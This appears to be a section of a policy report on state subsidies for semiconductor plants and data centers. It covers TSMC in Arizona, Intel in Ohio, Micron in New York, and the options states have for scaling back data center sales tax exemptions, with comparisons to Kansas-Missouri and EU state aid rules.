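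Arizona's credits protect the state against delay because the company applies for payment after the plant starts operating. An outside accountant confirms the company's investment and jobs, and the company then claims the credit over five years. The state can also reduce its grants. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *Arizona Competes Fund FY2025 Annual Report* (2025) shows that the insurer Nationwide, which promised 514 jobs and created none, received $350,000 instead of the proposed $2.5 million. TSMC's grant requires only 1,900 jobs, a target from its first plan, although the company had about 3,000 workers by early 2025.

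These protections work only if someone checks that companies meet the requirements. The Arizona Auditor General's *Performance Audit and Sunset Review Report 23-116* (2023) found that the state agency lacked proof that it had verified some requirements for nearly $11 million of incentives. The Arizona Auditor General's *18-Month Followup of Report 23-116* (2025) lists the main recommendation on verifying jobs and investment as implemented and 15 others as still in progress.

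Phoenix can't withhold a sewer it has already built, but it shares the risk with the state. Arizona refunds cities up to 80 percent of the cost of infrastructure for a large plant, using tax that the plant's building contractors pay. If the company never builds, there is no tax to refund, so the refund helps most when the city waits for construction to start before spending. The refund may also fall well short of 80 percent. Cities had used up both of the state's $100 million allocations by June 2026, and Scottsdale expected only $10 million to $20 million back on $110 million of work.

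TSMC had trouble finding workers, and its first Arizona fab opened about a year late, according to *Arizona's Search for Balance* (2026), another part of the Stanford case study. Axios Phoenix reported that in 2025 just over half of TSMC's 3,000 Arizona employees were American hires, and most of the rest were Taiwanese staff there temporarily to train them. TSMC moved up the start of production at the second fab from 2028 to late 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

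Local officials credit years of preparation for Arizona's smaller offer to TSMC. The state first approached the company in 2013, and by 2019 it had 115 chip-related companies. A state with that history can offer less because the company already gains from locating there. The officials have an interest in that explanation, but it fits the case of Ohio, which had to offer far more with a much smaller chip industry.

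### Intel in Ohio

Intel announced two fabs near Columbus in January 2022, with a budget of $20 billion, since raised to $28 billion, and 3,000 permanent jobs. Axios' *Intel's new timeline conflicts with promised deadline* (2025) breaks down the state's support:

- a $600 million grant toward the two fabs
- a $300 million grant for water reclamation
- a $475 million job creation tax credit
- about $300 million for roads and other infrastructure

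New Albany is spending another $180 million. The Office of Senator Moreno (2025) counts $2 billion in incentives and at least $691 million in infrastructure, though the two figures may overlap.

Intel first planned to start production in 2025, then delayed it to 2027 or 2028. Axios (2025) reported that in February 2025 Intel moved the first fab to 2030 or 2031 and the second to 2032. Intel slowed construction again that July while cutting 15 percent of its workforce, according to WYSU (2025). It said it wanted to match spending to customer demand. Hoodline's *Intel's New Albany Chip Factory Delayed to 2030 in Slow-Burn Buildout* (2026) gave nearly the same dates in March 2026.

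The region has had construction work in the meantime. By February 2025 workers had put in 6.4 million hours (WYSU 2025), or about 3,200 job-years. Intel had also hired some Ohioans and was training them at its fabs in Arizona, New Mexico and Oregon.

Ohio paid the $600 million three months after signing the grant agreement in 2023. The agreement gives Intel until December 31, 2028, to finish the project, but Intel now expects to finish at least a year late. The state can reclaim money or change the agreement. Repayment without interest would not fully compensate Ohio, because at 4 percent the state would have earned about $130 million on the money in five years.

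Reclaiming the grant might also push a struggling company to give up on the site. Ohio can instead charge Intel for an extension. Each extra year is worth $24 million at 4 percent, and the state could ask for that amount or for the right to buy back unused land. A spokesperson for JobsOhio called the state "a flexible partner", which weakens its negotiating position if it wants anything in return.

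Ohio can't rely on the federal government to enforce the schedule. In August 2025 it converted most of Intel's unpaid federal support into a stake of about 10 percent in the company, and in the same deal gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion in grants Intel had already received.

### Micron in New York

Micron says New York has made up to $5.5 billion available over the life of its project. Construction Owners' *Micron Delays New York Chip Fabs* reported that the county's industrial development agency was due to vote late in 2025 on another $1.76 billion in sales tax exemptions and $284 million in property tax relief. These amounts don't include low-cost electricity from the state's power authority.

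Micron originally planned to break ground on its New York plant in June 2024, according to TrendForce's *Micron's $100B Mega Fab Reportedly Delays Again* (2025), but did not start until January 2026. Construction Owners' *Micron Pushes Back $100B NY Megafab Start* (2025) reports that the company moved first production from 2028 to 2030 and now expects to keep building until 2041. Micron (2026) announced that it had poured the first concrete more than a quarter ahead of plan, but it was using a later schedule than the original. Its first new Idaho fab should produce wafers in mid-2027, about three years before the one in New York.

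Slow construction costs New York less than it costs Ohio, because New York pays its credits as Micron invests and hires. But Micron gets the sales tax exemption long before most of the 9,000 jobs exist. New York law requires the county agency to recover the state's share of an exemption if a company breaks the project's terms. Those terms therefore need a date and a job count for each fab, rather than a single job total for 2041.

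In *Micron NY Update*, a company briefing for local officials, Nehme (2026) forecasts $379 million a year in state revenue and $565 million in local revenue. At $379 million a year, the state would need about 14 and a half years to collect $5.5 billion. The forecast assumes more than 40,000 jobs outside Micron, or over four for every job at the fabs. The Arizona Commerce Authority assumes 2.5 for manufacturing as a whole, though well-paid chip jobs may support more. Using 2.5 would reduce total jobs, including Micron's own, from about 49,000 to 31,500. If revenue fell in proportion, the state would need more than 22 years to collect the same amount.

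### Which tests carry over

Federal money may decide whether a company builds in the United States at all, but a state's offer affects only which American site it chooses. To answer the but-for question, state officials should therefore identify the company's alternative American site and ignore comparisons with Taiwan. Large state offers probably sway more fab projects than ordinary incentives do, since Slattery estimated that about half of the firms in the large deals she studied would have gone elsewhere without them.

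Cost per job is more useful for judging a fab than a data center, but it should count only the fabs that the company has firmly committed to build. New York's figure of $611,000 per job assumes that Micron builds four fabs, the last 15 years away. If Micron built only the first two, employed 3,000 workers and received $2 billion from the state, the cost would be $667,000 per job.

Job targets also need a baseline when the company already has plants in the state. Otherwise the company can collect credits for hiring at a new fab while it cuts staff at an old one. A county can't prevent cuts at a rival company, as Maricopa found, but it can leave those jobs out of its forecast of net gains.

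A chip plant deal needs the same written terms on water, power and minimum tax payments as a data center deal, with more attention to timing. A city can build its water lines and treatment plants in stages and start each stage when the company reaches a construction milestone. New Albany and Licking County had to prepare for a fab opening in 2025, and the public works built for the fab will be in place at least five years before it opens.

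The national-security case does not help a county decide how much to pay. All leading-edge memory chips now come from East Asia, according to NIST, and a war or blockade there could cut off the supply. But the United States gains the same protection whether Micron builds in New York or Idaho, and local residents already help pay for it through their federal taxes. If that protection were worth $10 billion to the country, the share for residents of Onondaga County, where Clay is, would be about $14 million, because the county has about 0.14 percent of the American population. That is a twentieth of the proposed property tax relief.

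## Changing or ending a tax break already in law

A council can refuse a new deal, but when a state's exemption costs more than planned, the state has already promised it to the companies using it. Bloomberg Tax reports that 28 of the 38 states with data center incentives considered bills in 2026 to scale them back or end them, but it expects the incentives to survive. CBPP counted only eight states that passed limits, so most of the attempts probably stalled.

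The table lists the main choices open to a state, with a 2026 case for each.

| Choice | 2026 case | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Let it expire | Virginia's exemption ends in June 2035 | Companies that invest and hire enough can extend it to 2040 or 2050 |
| Repeal it for new projects | Ohio House Bill 957 would bar new agreements after October 1 | Introduced in May; in August the governor left the decision to his successor |
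| Repeal it altogether | Pennsylvania | Both chambers passed repeal language in June, but it had not reached the governor by mid-September |
| Make it partial | Washington State ended the exemption for replacement servers | In law; the governor now wants to end the rest for new data centers |
| Attach conditions | Virginia's House proposed clean energy terms | Left out of the June budget deal |
| Tax electricity use instead | Virginia | In force from July 2026 to June 2028 |
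| Pause approvals | Ohio and Illinois | Governors ordered the pauses in May and June |
| Halt construction | Maine | Governor vetoed the bill |

A state can also cap the exemption's total cost, the option that makes its budget most predictable. Virginia's lawmakers capped their new electricity tax but not the exemption.

### Why ending approvals saves little at first

Suppose a state approves five $1 billion data centers a year. By Walczak's figures, each saves $58.3 million in tax in its first year and $9.7 million in every later year. In the eleventh year, the state and its localities forgo about $777 million: $292 million for the five new sites and $485 million for the 50 older ones. If the state stops approving projects after ten years, it avoids the $292 million, but the $485 million annual loss continues until the older agreements expire.

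Ohio would save even less, because its largest agreements cover data centers that haven't been built yet. Amazon, Meta and Google keep the exemption for any data center they build in the state through at least 2055, 2056 and 2058, according to the public broadcaster WOUB, which cites the contracts. State Senator Kent Smith told VW Independent (2026) that ending the exemption would leave 76 percent of the market unaffected. If companies with such agreements built 76 percent of the new sites in the example above, the first-year saving would fall from $292 million to $70 million.

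Policy Matters Ohio's *Another chance to stop data center sales tax exemption* (2026) urged legislators to override the governor's 2025 veto of a ban on new exemption agreements, but acknowledged that the override would recover no revenue from existing ones.

Ohio could ask the companies to renegotiate. Its development director, Lydia Mihalik, raised the idea with legislators but expects the companies to do what is best for their business. Stein (2026), in *Legislature could rein in data centers' sales-tax break by taxing their equipment*, proposes that the state ask the companies to give up half of the exemption, and that the legislature tax data center equipment as property if they refuse. Most states have such a tax, including four of Ohio's five neighbors, and Ohio had one until 2009.

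Ohio gave up $1.57 billion in 2025, and half of that would be about $785 million a year if the companies keep buying as much. A property tax could reach companies whose agreements exempt them only from sales tax. But they would probably sue if the legislature wrote the tax to cancel their agreements, and some might put their next servers in another state.

### Whether repeal would break a contract

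Virginia could end its tax exemption for data centers early without breaching agreements on its standard form, although Terry Kilgore, the Republican minority leader in the state House, argued that the state had made promises to data centers and had to keep them. Companies sign the form, the Virginia Economic Development Partnership's *Memorandum of Understanding*, to get the exemption. Under it, any change the legislature makes to the law automatically amends the agreement, including a change to the exemption's end date. A company with different terms might have a stronger claim.

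Governor Abigail Spanberger said that being "a reliable partner" matters as much to companies as the incentives. A state that changes its terms halfway through may hurt its reputation, and companies may then trust its next promise less and ask for more money up front. But a company that signed this form knew the law could change, and probably allowed for it.

Other states can put the same clause in their agreements. The clause makes the exemption slightly less valuable to companies, because they can't count on getting it for all the years offered, but legislators don't have to wait decades to correct a program whose cost they underestimated.

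### How Virginia came to tax electricity

In February 2026 the Virginia Senate's budget committee voted to end the exemption on January 1, 2027, more than eight years early. Senator Louise Lucas, who chairs the committee, wanted to spend the added revenue on schools, transportation and social services, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*. The House wanted to keep the exemption and add conditions. The regular session ended on March 14 without a budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Impasse Over Data Center Tax Break Punts Budget Talks* (2026). A special session in April also failed to produce one.

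By then Lucas had lowered her request from $1.9 billion to $1.6 billion, and the industry had offered $1.1 billion over two years, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Tax Exemption Changes Still Holding Up Virginia Budget*. In June the Senate committee proposed keeping the exemption and charging data centers $35 to $45 per kilowatt of diesel generator capacity. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) reported that the fee would have raised $582 million in fiscal year 2027.

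Days before a possible government shutdown, Virginia's legislative chambers agreed to tax data centers' electricity use instead, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. Data centers pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, up to a combined $600 million a year (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). The tax can raise at most $1.2 billion over two years, $100 million more than the industry had offered.

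The tax applies immediately to every data center, including those with agreements that run for decades, without changing those agreements. It also costs a company much less than losing the exemption would, so the company is less likely to leave. Walczak's $1 billion model site uses about 280 million kilowatt-hours a year and would pay $3.1 million a year in tax, about a third of the $9.7 million that an exemption saves an established site at the average sales tax rate.

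But the tax revenue is capped. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, it reaches the cap when data centers use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 6,200 megawatts. Dominion Energy alone expects data center demand to grow from about 5,000 megawatts in 2025 to 10,000 in 2035. Once revenue reaches the cap, new data centers will add to the cost of the exemption without adding to the tax revenue. The cap is less than a third of the $1.94 billion that companies saved through the exemption in fiscal year 2025.

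The deal also required a legislative subcommittee to study the exemption and recommend, by December 15, 2026, ways to raise revenue from the industry. WTVR (2026) reported that the subcommittee's chair, Delegate Luke Torian, opposes ending the exemption early, and that its vice chair, Lucas, told the first meeting she did not "intend to back down". The recommendations will be ready for the 2027 session, but the exemption remains in force until legislators change it.

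### Partial exemptions and conditions

A state can reduce the cost of a tax break for existing data centers by taxing their replacement equipment. The Washington State governor's office expects the end of the exemption for replacement servers to raise $60 million a year. In his 2027–29 budget plan, Governor Bob Ferguson also proposes ending the exemption for servers and installation at new data centers, which would raise a little more than $25 million a year, according to Robinson. The legislature would have to approve the proposal. The exemption for replacements is larger because the state already has more than 100 data centers, all of which buy new servers.

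The drawback is that an owner facing a tax on replacement servers in one state can put them in a building it already has in another. This is harder when the first building has customers nearby or when power is hard to get elsewhere.

A state can also exempt only part of each purchase. Suppose ten data centers each save $10 million in sales tax and pay the state $3 million in other taxes, so the state collects $30 million. If the state halves the exemption, each data center that stays pays $8 million, and the state collects more than before if at least four stay. With full repeal, each pays $13 million and only three need to stay, but repeal probably drives more away. The example leaves out local property tax. A county loses that revenue whenever a data center leaves, so a change that helps the state could hurt the county badly. North Carolina's legislators tried to trim their exemption rather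 than end it.

Conditions work better when a company has to keep meeting them. Virginia requires 50 jobs, but an operator needs only one agreement per locality, even if it runs several complexes there. After the deadline for its targets, the company reports its jobs and investment every year, but under the standard agreement the state can't revoke the exemption based on those reports. A legislature that wants a company to keep 50 people employed has to make each year's exemption depend on that year's payroll.

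Virginia's House proposed letting data centers keep their sales tax exemption only if they met pollution conditions. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), they would have had to remove most on-site generators that emit carbon dioxide by July 2027, meet clean energy targets ten years before Dominion must, and install cleaner backup generators by July 2031. Companies that did not comply would have paid the tax, so the state would have gained either cleaner power or more revenue, but its budget office would not have known in advance which.

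### Pauses and moratoriums

Pausing approvals is the fastest choice because a governor can often do it without the legislature. Ohio Governor DeWine vetoed a ban on new exemption agreements in 2025, but in May 2026 he told the state's tax credit board to stop considering new applications while a legislative committee studied the industry. The pause covers only proposals submitted after the board's next meeting, and approved exemptions continue, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ohio Governor Directs Pause on New Data Center Sales, Use Tax Exemptions* (2026). Just before the pause began, the board approved exemptions worth an estimated $42.3 million for two data centers owned by Cologix.

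House Bill 957 would put the pause into law. Only one of the bill's ten co-sponsors is a Republican, the Columbus Free Press reported. The legislature deadlocked on data centers in June (Tomich, 2026, *Tax dispute derails Ohio effort to regulate data centers*). Donaldson (2026), in *DeWine*, reported in August that the governor considered the exemption a matter for the next governor, who takes office in January 2027 and could lift the pause as easily as DeWine imposed it.

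Illinois Governor JB Pritzker halted the state's data center incentives in June after legislators failed to act on a request to raise data centers' electricity rates, and he planned to press the issue again in November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Joins Ohio in Ordering Pause on Data Center Tax Credits* (2026). Pritzker used the pause to put pressure on the legislature. It also gives the companies a reason to accept higher rates, because they want the incentives back.

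A moratorium halts construction rather than ending tax breaks. Maine's governor vetoed one because it would have stopped the Jay project, but signed a ban on state tax incentives for data centers. Virginia senators of both parties have called for a pause on new development, according to The Commonwealth Institute. Spanberger has described a ban as "walking away from the table" (Rowe, 2026, *Spanberger distances herself from data center ban proposals*). In Washington State, a coalition of more than 100 organizations says Ferguson's plan falls far short and wants a moratorium.

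A moratorium on new data centers does little for a state budget, because existing ones keep buying servers tax-free and the state and counties give up the taxes that new ones would have paid. A moratorium makes more sense where residents worry mainly about power or water, since it gives utilities and regulators time to write rules before more data centers are built.

### Pennsylvania's unfinished repeal

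Pennsylvania's House voted in June to revoke the state's data center tax exemption, with support from both parties. Supporters included Representative Kyle Mullins, a Democrat whose home county has 16 proposed data centers, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026). The Senate also passed repeal language that month. By mid-September, the two chambers had not approved the same text, which they must do before a bill can go to the governor, according to Direct Message News' *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (2026).

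Until 2021, companies in Pennsylvania paid the tax and claimed a refund. The state then changed to a waiver that it does not track, so it can't give a precise cost for each company. Returning to refunds would show legislators what the exemption costs, even if they never repeal it.

Some of these laws received little scrutiny before they passed. Wisconsin legislators added the state's exemption to the 2023 budget, although an identical bill had never had a Senate hearing or vote. Both major-party candidates for governor said in 2026 that they wanted to end it, according to Focal News' *Wisconsin data center tax break entered law through 2023 budget amendment* (2026).

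### The case against repeal

The industry argues that repeal would stop construction. Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said the Virginia Senate's plan would "effectively halt investment" by companies that had spent more than $100 billion in the state in three years. STACK, which wants to build a campus at Berry Hill in southern Virginia, predicted that Virginia would lose proposed and active projects and that existing buildings would eventually have empty space, according to SWVA Today's *Va. budget leaders look for $1.6 billion from data centers*. Ohio's chamber of commerce and labor unions warned that even a pause would send projects elsewhere, Fortune (2026) reported.

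Data centers account for much of Dominion's expected growth, so the company had reason to take that threat seriously. Yet the day after the Senate committee's vote, its chief executive, Bob Blue, told investors that he expected the growth to continue. He was talking about demand over many years, much of it from existing or planned sites, and the plan was only a proposal. But his statement is better evidence than the trade group's, because Dominion had nothing to gain by playing down a real threat to its own sales.

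Sales tax is large enough to affect some decisions. Collins (2026) reports in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* that repeal could raise the cost of a new data center by 7 percent or more. In Walczak's model, the tax would add 5.8 percent, because about a quarter of the cost is for the building. The increase could reach 7 percent where the tax rate is high or equipment makes up nearly all of the cost.

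The risk is greatest for places with little else to attract a data center. Local leaders in southern Virginia were counting on the exemption to bring projects that Northern Virginia no longer wants. Danville's mayor, Alonzo Jones, wrote to budget negotiators that the region had "waited a long time" for such an opportunity. A state could repeal the exemption in its strongest market and keep it in poorer areas. Virginia already sets a lower investment minimum of $70 million in distressed localities. But the evidence for this approach is weak, because JLARC found that the exemption had brought such areas little growth.

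The National Taxpayers Union opposes repeal on principle. It regards data centers as the central infrastructure of an information economy and favors exempting business equipment in general, so it would widen the exemption. Its argument does not depend on companies leaving if the exemption ended, but it does not address how a legislature would replace the lost revenue.

The risk of losing projects also depends on what rival states do. Virginia's House speaker, Don Scott, defended the exemption by saying that Texas wants what Virginia has. Texas Governor Greg Abbott has since proposed ending the Texas exemption, so a company that left Virginia over its tax might be taxed in Texas too.

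### What companies did after earlier changes

The 2026 changes are too recent to show whether companies moved, but two older cases are useful. In the late 2000s, Washington State officials decided that data centers did not qualify for the manufacturers' exemption, so companies in rural Quincy owed sales tax on their servers. In August 2009 Microsoft announced that it would move its new Azure cloud service out of its Quincy data center because of the change in tax law. The legislature created an exemption for rural data centers in 2010, and Microsoft later expanded in Quincy.

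Microsoft moved computing work to another state but kept the building. We would expect this from a tax on servers, which companies replace every few years. But the change came during a deep recession, when companies were cutting spending anyway, and Microsoft had a reason to blame the tax because it was asking for an exemption.

Sweden ended a large electricity tax discount for data centers in July 2023. Less than a year later, Microsoft announced plans to spend about $3.2 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure there over two years. The case shows that a country with cheap, low-carbon electricity can end a tax break and still attract a very large investment when demand for AI is rising worldwide, though other projects may have gone elsewhere because of the tax.

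### The truce between Kansas and Missouri

States could avoid the risk of acting alone by agreeing to end their tax breaks together. In the earlier example of two competing states, such an agreement is worth $5 million a year to each, but each would still gain by breaking it.

The best-known American agreement covers Kansas City, which straddles the Kansas-Missouri border. For about a decade the two states paid companies to move offices across the border, sometimes by only a few miles. They spent more than $300 million, and the region gained almost nothing. In 2019 Missouri passed a law against using state incentives to attract jobs from the Kansas side, on condition that Kansas did the same. Kansas Governor Laura Kelly responded with an executive order.

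The condition solved part of the problem, because Missouri did not have to stop first. But the agreement did not cover companies from outside the region, so both states kept competing for new factories. Cities could still offer their own tax breaks, and a later Kansas governor could withdraw the order.

The truce also did not prevent the region's most expensive contest, which was over the Kansas City Chiefs, a football team that plays in Missouri. Both governors badly wanted the project, which made the truce harder to keep than it was for ordinary employers. In 2024 Kansas expanded a bond program to attract the team, and Missouri answered with its own offer. In December 2025 the Chiefs agreed to move to Kansas, where bonds repaid from sales tax and other public revenue would cover about 60 percent of a $3 billion stadium.

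A similar truce would be harder to arrange for data centers. Kansas City employers wanted to stay in the region, so an agreement between two states was enough. A company training AI models can choose among dozens of states. If Virginia and Maryland both ended their exemptions, it could build in Ohio. An agreement would have to include most of the places with enough electricity.

### Proposed interstate compacts

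An interstate compact is a contract between states that each legislature passes as a law. It would bind a state more firmly than a governor's order because a state can leave only on the compact's terms. Since 2019 legislators in more than a dozen states have introduced bills for a compact against corporate subsidies, but none has taken effect. Congress would have to approve any compact that increased the states' power at the expense of the federal government, and opponents could sue over whether this one does.

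The bills would mostly bar tax breaks and grants for a specific company, such as a negotiated abatement or a cash grant for a chip plant. They would probably not bar a sales tax exemption open to any data center that meets its conditions, even though this exemption is the most expensive break in many states.

Legislators could write a narrower version for data centers. Each state would pass a repeal that takes effect only after, say, five named rivals have passed one too. No state would have to end its tax break before the others, and legislators in a state that refused would have to explain to voters why the other states' repeals had not taken effect. But the state that expected to win the most projects would have the strongest reason to refuse.

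### The European Union's control of state aid

European Union treaties prohibit government aid that favors particular companies and affects trade between member countries, unless the European Commission, the EU's executive, approves it. A government usually has to notify the Commission before granting aid, although smaller aid that meets standard conditions is exempt. If a government grants aid unlawfully, the Commission can order it to recover the money with interest. Ireland had to collect about €13 billion in tax from Apple, against its wishes, after the EU's highest court upheld such an order in 2024.

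The Commission requires a company seeking aid for a large investment to show that, without the aid, it would not have invested or would have invested elsewhere. The aid can't exceed the extra cost of the chosen site, and the maximum share of the investment it can cover falls as the project gets bigger. Governments also can't use this kind of aid to move a plant from one member country to another.

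BMW's electric car plant in Leipzig shows how the test works. Germany wanted to give the company about €45 million. BMW had compared Leipzig with Munich and calculated that Leipzig would cost €17 million more. In 2014 the European Commission therefore allowed €17 million, and the courts later rejected BMW's appeals. An American county could make the same calculation if it had the company's comparison of sites, but it cannot require the company to provide one or stop a rival from paying more.

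American states compete for data centers by offering sales tax exemptions, but this kind of competition barely exists in Europe. EU countries charge value-added tax, which businesses generally reclaim on their purchases, so a data center usually bears no lasting sales tax on its servers and needs no special exemption. Walczak wants American sales taxes to treat business purchases in much the same way.

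The EU's rules have also loosened. Since 2023 the Commission has let governments match the subsidies a company could get outside Europe for some clean technology projects. In 2024 it approved €5 billion of German aid for a chip plant led by TSMC. Richer countries can afford more of this aid than poorer ones. The United States has no equivalent of the Commission. Congress could probably limit state subsidies through its power over interstate commerce, but in the CHIPS Act it instead made a state or local incentive a condition of federal grants.
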